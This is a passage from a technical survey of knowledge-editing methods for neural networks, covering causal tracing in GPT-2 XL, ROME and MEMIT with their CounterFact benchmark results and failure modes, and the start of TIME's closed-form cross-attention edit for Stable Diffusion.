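They averaged this over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL already completed correctly. The correct word had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run, a loss of about 18.6 percentage points. Restoring states near the end of the network at the last word of the prompt recovered much of this loss, as expected, since the model computes its prediction from there. More surprisingly, restoring states in the middle layers at the last token of the subject ("Needle" in the example) also helped. A single hidden state there, at layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss.

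A hidden state sums the contributions of all the layers below it, so Meng and colleagues next restored only the MLP or only the attention contributions. Restoring one of these in a single layer did almost nothing, so they restored ten neighboring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, the MLP effect peaked at 6.6 points and the attention effect at 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last word of the prompt.

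A further test restored a clean hidden state at the subject's last token but held the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring states in higher layers kept most of its effect. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values produced no such change. The answer evidently depends on what the middle MLP blocks do to the subject's hidden state.

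GPT-2 reads from left to right, so its processing of "Needle" cannot use the later words "is in downtown", which show that the prompt calls for a location. If the MLP blocks retrieve the location at "Needle", they must retrieve it along with other properties of the Space Needle. Meng and colleagues therefore proposed that the middle MLP blocks add known properties to the subject's hidden state, and that attention in higher layers copies the relevant information to the end of the prompt. Kowshik and Feucht (2024) describe a later experiment in *Factual Association* that fits this account. Switching off the MLP steps in ten layers reduced the rate at which the subject's hidden state yielded its attributes by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

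Some prompts were exceptions to the averages. The decisive token was "Windows" for "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi" for "Mitsubishi Electric". The size of the MLP peak also depends on the procedure. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) replaced the subject with a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, instead of adding noise. The clear peak around layer 16 then no longer stood out, and across their settings noise gave peaks two to five times as high. They suspect that noise puts the model into states it never enters on real text. Restoring several layers together also tended to give a peak at least 20% higher than the sum of the single-layer effects.

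Other models mostly show the same early site, but the relative contributions of attention and MLP layers vary. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found the MLP pattern in GPT and LLaMA models, but in models based on Qwen the earliest attention layers contributed more than the MLP blocks. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, also found that early attention contributed in Qwen2.5, but its role was secondary to that of the MLP site. Some newer models split each MLP block into many separate "experts", and Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, caution that a block can restore a fact even when no single expert accounts for the effect.

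### Building the memory key and the memory value

For GPT-2 XL, ROME edits $W_{proj}$ in layer 18, around the center of the MLP effect. The memory key is the middle vector at the subject's last token, which varies with the words before the subject. ROME therefore averages it over several random beginnings:

$$k_* = \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N k(x_j + s),$$

where $s$ is the subject, $x_j$ is a short text that the model itself generated, and $k(\cdot)$ is the middle vector at the subject's last token. The main text of the ROME paper gives 50 beginnings of 2 to 10 tokens, whereas its appendix lists 20. The exact number matters little. Using no beginnings at all lowered the overall benchmark score from 89.2 to 86.1, while using more or longer ones left it almost unchanged.

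Nothing in this key refers to the fact under revision. The Space Needle's location, height and architect all share one memory key, so the new memory value has to change the location and leave the rest alone. ROME looks for such a value by gradient descent. It replaces the block's output at the subject's last token with a trial vector $z$, runs the remaining layers, and adjusts $z$ to minimize

$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N -\log P_z(o^*\mid x_j+p)\;+\;\lambda\,D_{KL}\big(P_z(\cdot\mid p')\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid p')\big).$$

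Here $p$ is the prompt, $o^*$ is the new object ("Paris"), and $P_z$ is the model's prediction with $z$ in place. The first term shrinks as the model gives "Paris" more probability. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. It compares the model's predictions for the prompt $p'$, "Space Needle is a", before and after the substitution, and so penalizes any $z$ that makes the model describe the Space Needle as something other than a tower. The search takes at most 20 steps and changes no weights. The resulting $z$ becomes $v_*$.

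### Inserting the pair

The last step inserts the pair with the rank-one update from the image-generator work, using a $C$ estimated from Wikipedia text. The output of $W_{proj}$ goes into the hidden state with no nonlinear step in between, so the formula for the column vector, $(v_*-W_0k_*)/(k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*)$, holds exactly here. The whole edit takes about two seconds on one graphics card.

Only this insertion has a closed form. Gradient descent finds the target $v_*$, whereas in image generators it found the column vector directly. Both searches can reach the same edits, because the column vector is the gap $v_*-W_0k_*$ divided by a number. Least squares determines which inputs the edit affects, and gradient descent through the rest of the network determines how the edit changes them. A successful edit therefore supports the claim that the subject has a usable memory key, but gives little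 support to the claim that training had stored "Seattle" under it.

Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) found in *Rebuilding ROME* that the group's released code departed slightly from the formula, using the averaged key in some places and the key without a prefix in others. The denominator $k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*$ is always positive when the same key is used throughout, but with two different keys it can be close to zero, which makes the update huge. Certain single edits produced such updates, after which the model repeated one word. Using the averaged key throughout removed these collapses and hardly changed the overall score, which was 89.18 over 5,000 separate edits of GPT-2 XL, compared with 89.35 for the original code.

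The correction also showed how much an edit depends on the prompt producing the right key. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) examined the facts that had caused collapses. For the subjects of these facts, the key without a prefix differs greatly from the averaged key, so a corrected edit often failed when the subject came first in the prompt. Putting one of the random prefixes before the prompt made the edit work in every such case on GPT-2 XL, but the edit carried over to only 17% of rephrased prompts.

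### CounterFact

zsRE, an existing test, checks whether an edited model gives the new answer to a question, gives it again when the question is reworded, and still answers an unrelated question correctly. ROME reached 99.8% on the edited question. The unrelated questions revealed little, because accuracy on them barely changed from about 24% under any method. They can also miss side effects, since an edit to a fact about the Eiffel Tower is more likely to disturb facts about the Louvre than randomly chosen ones.

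Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements with tests for each. One record changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. Two paraphrased prompts test whether the model still gives the new answer when the wording changes. Ten *neighborhood prompts* test whether the old answer is preserved for other subjects where it is correct, such as the Turkish Red Crescent, which is also based in Ankara. False statements make the test harder because the model usually assigns the true answer a higher probability before the edit.

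An edit succeeds on the original prompt (efficacy) or on a paraphrase (generalization) if the new object becomes more probable than the old one. On a neighborhood prompt (specificity), the old object must remain the more probable of the two. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three percentages, which is low if any one of them is low. On GPT-2 XL, with 7,500 records and a separate edit for each, the results in 2022 were:

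| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrases | Neighborhood | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning with a cap on each weight's change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| Knowledge Neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 35.6 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| MEND trained on CounterFact | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 | 14.9 |
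| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

Plain fine-tuning taught the model the new statement but also spread it to most of the neighbors. Capping the weight changes protected the neighbors, but the edit then carried over to fewer paraphrases. MEND, which trains a second network to predict suitable weight changes, got nearly every neighbor wrong after training on this kind of edit. ROME lost less than three points on the neighbors, and its edits carried over to almost all paraphrases. On the larger GPT-J, with 2,000 records, ROME scored 99.9 on the new statements, 99.1 on the paraphrases and 78.9 on the neighbors, while plain fine-tuning scored 10.3 on the neighbors.

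Knowledge Neurons applies the per-neuron view by selecting about ten neurons or fewer and altering only their values. It barely changed the model's answers, which favors the whole-matrix view. This evidence is not decisive, because the method came from work on BERT, a different kind of model, and ran here on default settings. The table also lacks a version of ROME with the identity in place of $C$, so, as with the image generators, it can't show how much of the specificity comes from $C^{-1}$.

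The neighborhood test's prompts never mention the edited subject, so the test misses errors that appear only after the subject is mentioned. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) placed the edited statement in front of each neighborhood prompt. On GPT-2 XL, ROME's score fell from 76% to 14%. The extra sentence also lowered the unedited model's score, but only from 78% to 52%, and capped fine-tuning fell from 71% to 38%. A smaller GPT-2 that ROME had edited to place the Louvre in Rome would also give Rome as Obama's birthplace once a text had mentioned the Louvre.

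This is unsurprising given the design of the edit. $C^{-1}$ helps separate the edited subject from other subjects, but it can't separate different questions about the same subject, because they share a memory key. After the edit, each mention of the Louvre adds a vector to the hidden state. Gradient descent optimized this vector to make the model output "Rome", and it can affect the model's predictions at later words whatever the topic. The only protection against this is the second term in the objective used to find $v_*$, which covers a single prompt.

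Efficacy scores near 100% also depend on lenient marking. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested the corrected version of ROME on the chat model Llama-2-7b. Later work usually tests edits by giving the model the correct answer's earlier words and cutting off its reply at the answer's length. Tested this way, the edits succeeded on 99.6% of CounterFact records. The success rate was 83.6% when the model had to write its own answer and decide where to stop. It was 58.5% on a new set of ordinary questions that the model had previously answered wrongly.

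### Editing other layers, tokens and matrices

Meng and colleagues repeated the edit at different layers and tokens. It worked best at the subject's last token, where generalization and specificity both peaked in the middle layers, with generalization highest at layer 18. Edits at earlier or later tokens generalized poorly, damaged neighboring facts, or both. The group took this agreement with causal tracing as confirmation that it had found where the model stores facts, a conclusion that later work disputes.

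"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" also tests editing attention instead, by fine-tuning the query, key and value matrices in layer 33, near the attention peak, with a cap on how much the weights can change. After an edit to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model repeated the new statement when given the original prompt. But when asked what the Eiffel Tower was, it still answered that the tower was a symbol of France, while the ROME-edited model called it the symbol of Rome. This suggests that late attention helps to choose the next word and does not hold the fact. However, the two edits differ in optimization method as well as in which matrices they change, so the comparison doesn't test whether a least-squares edit of attention matrices could work.

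### Longer texts and stated limits

Freely generated text shows whether an edit has consequences beyond its own wording. After ROME edited GPT-2 XL to place Liberty Island in Scotland, the model wrote that the island's surroundings included Loch Lomond, a lake the edit had not mentioned. After capped fine-tuning, the model described the island as a university campus, a fault Meng and colleagues call *essence drift*. ROME could also cause this fault. When it made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, one of the resulting texts described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

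Fifteen volunteers compared texts from models with 50 different edits. They were 1.8 times as likely to pick ROME's text as the text from capped fine-tuning when judging which was more consistent with the new fact, but 1.3 times less likely to pick it when judging which was more fluent. The automatic measure of repetitiveness had not detected this loss of fluency. In *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024), raters scored ROME's passages well for consistency with the edit but preferred the unedited model on nearly every other quality.

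Meng and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They studied only factual associations, not logical, spatial or numerical knowledge. Even after a successful edit, the model fills in plausible details that have no basis and are probably false. The edits also work in only one direction. The model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. This follows from the choice of key. A prompt that starts from Seattle produces a different middle vector at the point where the model looks up its answer, and the update was not designed to change the output for that vector.

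ROME changes one fact at a time. The paper presents it as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, not as a practical way to keep them up to date.

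## MEMIT: writing thousands of facts at once (2022 to 2026)

Updating a model can take many edits, since a single election may change hundreds of facts. Running ROME once per fact soon fails. On GPT-J, it worked well for 10 facts, but its performance had begun to decline by 32. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) therefore derived MEMIT, a method that updates a whole batch of facts at once. They used it to write the results of the 2022 US midterm elections into GPT-J. The edited model preferred the new answer for every original prompt and for 94% of the paraphrases.

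### The batch solve

Suppose that a layer already holds many pairs, with their memory keys as the columns of $K_0$ and their memory values as the columns of $V_0$. The new facts supply further columns, $K_1$ and $V_1$. MEMIT looks for the matrix with the smallest total squared error on both sets:

$$W_1=\arg\min_W \|WK_0-V_0\|^2+\|WK_1-V_1\|^2.$$

This is ordinary least squares on a longer list of pairs, so Kohonen's normal equation applies to the two blocks placed side by side:

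$$W_1\,[K_0\;K_1][K_0\;K_1]^\top=[V_0\;V_1][K_0\;K_1]^\top.$$

Write $W_1=W_0+\Delta$ and multiply out the blocks:

$$(W_0+\Delta)(K_0K_0^\top+K_1K_1^\top)=V_0K_0^\top+V_1K_1^\top.$$

If the old matrix was the least-squares solution for the old pairs, then $W_0K_0K_0^\top=V_0K_0^\top$. Subtracting this removes the old values:

$$\Delta\,(K_0K_0^\top+K_1K_1^\top)=(V_1-W_0K_1)K_1^\top.$$

With $C_0=K_0K_0^\top$ and $R=V_1-W_0K_1$, the solution is

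$$\Delta=RK_1^\top(C_0+K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}.$$

Each column of $R$ is the gap between the desired and current outputs for one new fact. The product $RK_1^\top$ is a sum of outer products like those of 1972, with one term per fact. Multiplying by the inverse corrects for overlap among the new memory keys and between them and the old ones. The rank of the change can now be as high as the number of new facts, but the matrix to invert stays the same size however many facts there are. In GPT-2 XL, it is 6,400 by 6,400.

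Meng and colleagues state that the subtraction assumes pretraining left the layer at a least-squares optimum. As with ROME, the method works whether or not this is true.

The old memory keys $K_0$ are unknown, so MEMIT uses ROME's estimate, the average of $kk^\top$ over Wikipedia text, and multiplies it by a weight $\lambda$ to get $C_0$. Since $C_0$ is a sum over the old pairs rather than an average, $\lambda$ represents the number of old pairs. It is typically 15,000, so a batch of 10,000 new facts has considerable weight against the old ones. Raising $\lambda$ helped the model keep more of its neighboring facts and its fluency, but fewer edits succeeded and fewer carried over to paraphrases. The overall score peaked at $\lambda$ around 10,000.

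Gandikota and colleagues later presented UCE, their method for erasing concepts from image generators, as a generalization of this solve.

### A soft constraint in place of a hard one

ROME requires the new pair to hold exactly, whereas MEMIT only counts its error alongside the others. The earlier $2\times2$ example shows the difference. The old matrix is the identity, the stored memory keys are $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and the edit asks $(1,1)$ to return $(0,1)$. With $C_0=\begin{bmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{bmatrix}$, MEMIT's formula gives

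$$\Delta=\begin{bmatrix}-1\\0\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}1&1\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}3&2\\2&2\end{bmatrix}^{-1}=\begin{bmatrix}0&-0.5\\0&0\end{bmatrix},\qquad W_1=\begin{bmatrix}1&-0.5\\0&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

The edited key now returns $(0.5,1)$, halfway between its old value $(1,1)$ and its new value $(0,1)$. The key $(1,0)$ still returns $(1,0)$. The outdated pair is still part of $C_0$, so the edited key has two values and least squares returns their average. Under ROME's hard constraint, the outdated pair did not affect the result.

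For a single edit, the part of the gap that MEMIT closes is

$$\frac{s}{1+s},\qquad s=k_*^\top C_0^{-1}k_*.$$

In the example, $s=1$. Multiplying $C_0$ by 10 would reduce the step from one half to one eleventh, and shrinking $C_0$ towards zero would make the result approach ROME's. The same formula explains why values of $\lambda$ in the thousands are reasonable. Averaged over ordinary text, $k^\top(\mathbb{E}[kk^\top])^{-1}k$ equals the number of entries in a memory key, which is 16,384 in GPT-J. With $\lambda=15{,}000$, $s$ is about 1.1 for a key with this average value, so one edit in one layer closes roughly half of its gap.

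### Both methods under one objective

Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, showed that ROME and MEMIT solve versions of the same problem. Each keeps $WK_0$ close to $W_0K_0$ (preservation) while mapping the new memory keys to their new values (memorization).

For one fact, ROME's and MEMIT's changes both use the direction $C_0^{-1}k_*$ and differ only in size, so the methods perform similarly in practice. Gupta and colleagues made 1,000 separate edits with each method, restricting MEMIT to a single layer. The overall CounterFact scores were 89.6 for ROME and 89.5 for MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, and 92.3 for both on GPT-J. The largest gap was on Llama-2-7b, where ROME's edits carried over to 96.7% of paraphrases and MEMIT's to 91.7%.

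The group also extended the hard constraint to batches, in a method called EMMET:

$$\Delta=R\,(K_1^\top C_0^{-1}K_1)^{-1}K_1^\top C_0^{-1}.$$

With one fact, this formula is the same as ROME's. With many, the matrix in brackets is often so close to singular that its inverse magnifies rounding errors, so Gupta and colleagues added $0.1$ times the identity to it. EMMET then performed almost exactly like MEMIT in batches of up to 10,000 facts, and the two reduced the model's performance on four ordinary language tasks by similar amounts. They concluded that an exact constraint brings no benefit, probably because the averaged memory key is only an approximation.

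That conclusion is weaker than it looks. Adding $\alpha I$ inside the brackets turns EMMET's formula into MEMIT's, with the weight on the old pairs multiplied by $\alpha$. The stabilized method no longer imposes a hard constraint, so the comparison was between two settings of the same soft constraint. This also explains the group's finding that EMMET needed a larger preservation weight to reach the same peak score.

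### Spreading the change over several layers

MEMIT also divides each edit among several layers, a step that Gupta and colleagues treat as separate from the objective. Causal tracing on GPT-J had suggested that the MLP blocks in layers 3 to 8 all contribute to recalling a fact. Meng and colleagues edited all six so that each layer's weights would change less, since smaller changes tend to do less harm.

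For each fact, gradient descent first finds a hidden state $z_i$ for the subject's last token at layer 8 that makes the model predict the new object. MEMIT then works upwards from layer 3. At layer $l$ it computes the current memory keys, measures the gap between $z_i$ and the current hidden state at layer 8, and asks the layer for a share of that gap:

$$r_i^l=\frac{z_i-h_i^8}{8-l+1}.$$

These shares are the columns of $R$ in the batch solve. MEMIT adds $\Delta$ to the layer's matrix, reruns the model to get new activations, and moves up one layer. The update at layer 3 is therefore meant to close a sixth of the gap, the update at layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and the update at layer 8 whatever is left.

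The reruns are necessary because changing layer 3 alters the memory keys of every layer above it. A soft constraint also usually produces less than the requested share of the change, and the reruns let later layers correct the shortfall, except in layer 8, the last layer edited.

In tests of different layer ranges, editing more layers improved efficacy, generalization and specificity. Edits to late MLP blocks did considerably worse, as did edits to attention modules in early or late layers. How much it helps to spread edits across layers depends on the batch size and the model. Gupta and colleagues found that a single layer could handle batches of up to 4,096 facts in GPT-J, 1,024 in GPT-2 XL and 256 in Llama-2-7b. For larger batches, spreading the edits helped the two GPT models but not Llama-2-7b.

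### Ten thousand edits

The main test wrote 10,000 CounterFact statements into GPT-J. MEMIT inserted them together, while ROME inserted them one after another:

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrases | Neighborhood | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited GPT-J | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 22.4 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 67.6 |
| MEND | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 | 23.1 |
| Sequential ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 50.3 |
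| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 85.8 |

ROME's score of 50.3 is about what a model choosing at random would get, because each of the three tests compares the probabilities the model gives to two objects. On the question-answering test zsRE, where guessing doesn't help, the ROME-edited model answered 0.9% of unrelated questions correctly, compared with 27.0% before editing. Fine-tuning did well on the probability tests but made the model's free text extremely repetitive. MEMIT's text was about as varied as the original model's, although its neighborhood score was ten points lower. On the larger GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, MEMIT scored 82.0 overall.

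The GPT-J run took 7.4 hours. Finding the targets $z_i$ by gradient descent took 6.5 of those hours, and the least-squares part took less than an hour.

A stricter test gave more uneven results across models. In *NAMET*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025) counted an edit as successful only if the model produced the new object, and they put unrelated five-token texts before the prompts. After 10,000 simultaneous edits, MEMIT's success rate was 93.8% on Llama-3-8B and 90.1% on Qwen2.5-7B, but 62.1% on DeepSeek-7B, 48.0% on Llama-2-13B and 25.0% on Llama-2-7B.

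### Repeated edits

Facts rarely arrive in a single batch, so an editor has to change the same matrices repeatedly. In principle, the editor could add $K_1K_1^\top$ to $C_0$ after each batch, so that the next solve would protect the new pairs too. For one layer with fixed memory keys and targets, the result would be identical to a single large batch. The usual procedure leaves $C_0$ unchanged, so it does not specifically protect earlier edits.

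Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, used MEMIT to insert 2,000 CounterFact statements into GPT-J one at a time. The model got steadily worse at recalling neighboring facts and forgot some earlier edits. After about 1,400 edits, the weights of the edited layers diverged sharply from their original values, and the model forgot most of the inserted facts. ROME reached this point after 100 to 1,000 edits, depending on the sample, and lost about three times as many earlier edits before then.

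The two collapses seem to have different causes. The statement that broke a ROME-edited model also broke an unedited one, which fits the mismatched keys later found in ROME's code. The statement that triggered MEMIT's collapse did no harm as a first edit, so the damage must have accumulated over earlier edits.

Later results vary between models. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) reports that ROME had lost all its edits on GPT-J by the 25th edit, while MEMIT kept all of its own at every recorded checkpoint. It concludes that instability is not a general property of weight editing. But keeping the edits doesn't guarantee a working model. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026), 1,000 successive MEMIT edits left a Qwen model with 60.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but reduced a Mistral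 model to 24.3%, about the score expected from guessing among four options. Edit success remained at 100% throughout, and the neighborhood scores looked unremarkable. The experiment used a smaller sample for the second-moment matrix than MEMIT's published setting, which may have worsened the results.

Null-space methods confine edits to directions that preserved inputs don't use. They last longer but also collapse eventually, according to *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026). *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) points out that the protection is only approximate because those directions are estimated from a finite sample.

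### Overlapping memory keys

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, worked out what repeated rank-one edits do to other stored pairs. After $n$ edits with the same $C$, the output for another memory key $k_j$ has changed by

$$\sum_{i=1}^n p(k_i,k_j)\,(v_i-W_{i-1}k_i),\qquad p(k_i,k_j)=\frac{k_i^\top C^{-1}k_j}{k_i^\top C^{-1}k_i}.$$

The coefficient $p$ is the proportion of each correction that leaks into the output for $k_j$. This is what remains of the 1972 crosstalk after $C^{-1}$ has reduced it. Editing leaves every other pair intact only if all these coefficients are zero.

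Hu and colleagues measured $p$ between 128 subjects in eleven models from the GPT, Pythia and Llama families. Most values were close to zero, and they clustered more tightly there in larger models, but every layer had exceptions. In the first layer of GPT-J, the coefficient between "Vladimir Mayakovsky" and "Vladimir Bukovsky" was 1.00, so an edit there that made French Mayakovsky's native language would do the same for Bukovsky. They suggest that such pairs are closely related in meaning.

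This example has a simpler explanation. GPT-J computes attention and MLP outputs in parallel, so its first MLP block receives only the current token's embedding. Two names that end in the same token must therefore have the same memory key in that block. This would also explain their other example, "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1", which puzzled them because different companies make the two products. MEMIT edits GPT-J from layer 3 upwards, where the hidden state already contains information from the rest of the name.

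The derivation also does not establish how quickly interference builds up. Hu and colleagues call overlap the fundamental reason repeated editing fails, but the coefficients they measured center on zero, so positive and negative contributions could partly cancel.

Overlap also matters within a single batch. Dai and colleagues found that MEMIT's success rate on Llama-2-7B fell from 98.5% with 200 simultaneous edits to 86.8% with 1,000. Of the failures at 1,000 edits, 73% involved memory keys in the more crowded half of the batch, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

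However, their own fix suggests that the keys are only part of the problem. It changes one line of MEMIT's code so that, during the search for the targets, padding tokens come before the shorter prompts instead of after them. The least-squares formula and the method for computing memory keys stay the same. In the strict test of 10,000 edits on Llama-2-7B, this change raised the success rate from 25.0% to 89.1%, so most of the failures on that model evidently came from poor targets.

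Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, found another fault in the same search. MEMIT and most of its successors take very large gradient steps and then shrink the result to a permitted length, which produces target vectors unlike the model's normal ones. Cutting the step size from 0.5 to 0.01 brought the targets back into the normal range. This change alone beat a method that added three sets of constraints to MEMIT to keep edits from changing the answers to other questions about the subject.

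Edits may also disturb structure that several entities share. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on an artificial world of 2,048 entities arranged in rings, and the model's internal vectors reproduced the rings. A ROME edit that gave one entity a new neighbor distorted the whole ring, and the distortion grew with the distance between the old neighbor and the new one. The model then made mistakes about entities that were not part of the edit. Similar distortions appeared in Llama and Mamba models after edits to facts about the days of the week.

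### Longer prompts and different wording

An edit has to work in the middle of a conversation as well as at the start of a prompt. Dai and colleagues edited 200 facts and put unrelated text before the test prompts. On Llama-2-7B, MEMIT's success rate fell from 98.5% without a prefix to 84.2% with 5 tokens and 77.4% with 50. It was 66.5% in a further test with 200 tokens. On Qwen2.5-7B, the rate fell only about four points as the prefix grew from 5 to 200 tokens, so this weakness also depends heavily on the model.

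The memory key still contains the subject and not the question, so MEMIT has the same trouble as ROME with other facts about the same subject. Ye and colleagues edited three recent models and asked them about a different property of the edited subject. The models gave the new object a higher probability than the correct answer in 70% to 75% of cases, compared with 2% to 6% before editing. They answered questions about the same property of other subjects wrongly in only 18% to 21% of cases, not far above the unedited rate.

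The same models did better in ordinary chat. When a question required combining the edited fact with another one, they usually reasoned in steps. The MEMIT-edited models scored 52 to 61 out of 100 for answers consistent with the edit, compared with 3 to 6 for the unedited models. A language model scored the answers, and human raters largely agreed with its scores.

When a batch contains several edits to one subject, they conflict because they share a memory key but have different targets. Least squares averages those targets, as it did in the $2\times2$ example. A variant called MEMIT-Merge avoids this by searching for one target that satisfies all of the subject's new facts. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, tested both methods with instruction-style questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 50.5% correctly after editing with MEMIT and 75.5% after editing with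 MEMIT-Merge.

They blame part of the remaining failure on $C^{-1}$. Rewording a prompt changes the subject's memory key only slightly, but $C^{-1}$ magnifies any part of that change in directions that ordinary text seldom uses. In their measurements, rewording shifted the edited layer's output by 26.1 on average, while a shift of about 23.3 was enough to lose the new answer. Replacing $C$ with the identity matrix reduced the shift to 17.4.

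Their method makes this replacement and also searches for the target over more varied prompts. It raised the success rate to 86.7%, with 63.3% accuracy on unrelated facts, compared with 63.8% for MEMIT-Merge. This comparison is close to the control missing from the earlier experiments on image generators and ROME, and it suggests that $C$ contributes little to specificity. Liu and colleagues explain that memory keys for different subjects are almost at right angles, with a cosine of about 0.04, so there is little overlap for $C^{-1}$ to remove.

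The evidence is not conclusive, because the unedited model scored 64.3% on the same unrelated facts and every method scored close to that. Hu and colleagues also found the opposite geometry in the last layer of two Llama-3 models, where the angles between raw memory keys did not tend towards 90 degrees until $C$ rescaled them. Whether an editor can do without $C$ may therefore depend on the model and the layer.

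## TIME: the first closed-form edit of cross-attention (2023)

If a user asks for "a pack of roses", Stable Diffusion draws red ones, although the prompt names no color. Orgad and colleagues call such defaults *implicit assumptions*. They wanted to edit the model itself so that both "a pack of roses" and "a vase of roses" would give blue roses, while a poppy field stayed red. Their method, TIME (Text-to-Image Model Editing), solves nearly the same least-squares problem as MEMIT, but it needs neither gradient descent nor statistics about the layer's usual inputs.

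### Why the cross-attention projections

Meng and colleagues had used causal tracing to decide which layers of a language model to edit. Orgad and colleagues chose the cross-attention layers based on the architecture, without such an experiment, because text and image meet there and $W_K$ and $W_V$ act on the text alone. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) later applied causal tracing to Stable Diffusion and found the relevant states spread across the whole U-Net.

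The choice had some experimental support. Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion*, taught Stable Diffusion new concepts, such as a user's own dog, from a few photographs. When they fine-tuned the whole network, the cross-attention weights changed proportionally more than the others, although they make up only 5% of the parameters. Training just $W_K$ and $W_V$, along with an embedding for the new word, worked about as well as training everything. So changing these matrices is enough to alter what a word produces.

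A few months before TIME, Kumari and colleagues also solved a least-squares problem on these matrices. To merge two separately trained concepts, they required the new matrix to reproduce the fine-tuned outputs for both concepts' words exactly, while changing the outputs for about 1,000 random captions as little as possible. This is ROME's hard constraint with several inputs, and the captions supply the second-moment matrix. The targets, however, came from 250 steps of training on pictures of each concept. TIME's novelty was to use only a formula to change what the model generates for an existing prompt.

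### Matching two prompts

The user writes a *source prompt*, "a pack of roses", and a *destination prompt*, "a pack of blue roses". The text encoder converts both into embeddings. For each token in the source prompt, TIME finds the same token in the destination prompt and pairs their embeddings, $c_i$ and $c_i^*$. "Blue" has no match in the source prompt, so TIME discards its embedding. It still affects the edit because the encoder has already mixed information from "blue" into the embeddings of the tokens after it, including "roses".

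The encoder computes each token's embedding from that token and the ones before it, as Arad, Orgad and Belinkov (2023) explain in *ReFACT*. "A", "pack" and "of" come before "blue", so their embeddings are identical in the two prompts. The target for each of these pairs is therefore the current output, which protects a few common words from the edit. The requested change comes from "roses" and the tokens after it, including padding. Stable Diffusion pads every prompt to 77 tokens, and TIME includes the padding embeddings in the edit, so for a short prompt most of the pairs in the least-squares problem are padding.

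The old matrices supply the targets:

$$k_i^* = W_K c_i^*,\qquad v_i^* = W_V c_i^*.$$

These are the attention keys and attention values that the unedited model computes for the longer prompt. Copying them replaces the gradient descent that took up most of MEMIT's running time.

### The ridge solution

Write $W_0$ for either projection matrix before the edit and $v_i^*$ for its targets. TIME chooses the new matrix by

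$$W_1=\arg\min_W \sum_i \|Wc_i-v_i^*\|^2+\lambda\|W-W_0\|^2.$$

The last term is the *ridge penalty*. It adds up the squared changes to all the weights and multiplies the total by $\lambda$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\sum_i (W_1c_i-v_i^*)c_i^\top+\lambda(W_1-W_0)=0,$$

and collecting the terms in $W_1$ gives

$$W_1=\Big(\lambda W_0+\sum_i v_i^*c_i^\top\Big)\Big(\lambda I+\sum_i c_ic_i^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

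The inverse always exists, because adding $\lambda I$ raises every eigenvalue of the second bracket to at least $\lambda$. A few prompts can't span all 768 dimensions of Stable Diffusion 1.4's text embeddings, so without this term the bracket would usually have no inverse. Later methods kept the term for that reason. Novello and Tonello include it when they write out UCE's objective and note that it guarantees invertibility.

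The formula is not specific to Stable Diffusion. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes UCE as a generalization of TIME that works with any architecture that has linear cross-attention projections.

### The identity in place of the second-moment matrix

To compare this with MEMIT, put the source embeddings side by side as the columns of $K_1$ and the gaps $v_i^*-W_0c_i$ as the columns of $R$. Subtracting $W_0$ from the solution gives the change to the weights:

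$$\Delta_{\text{TIME}}=RK_1^\top(\lambda I+K_1K_1^\top)^{-1},\qquad \Delta_{\text{MEMIT}}=RK_1^\top(C_0+K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}.$$

The formulas differ in one term, and the two methods also fill in the other terms differently:

| Part of the solve | MEMIT | TIME |
|---|---|---|
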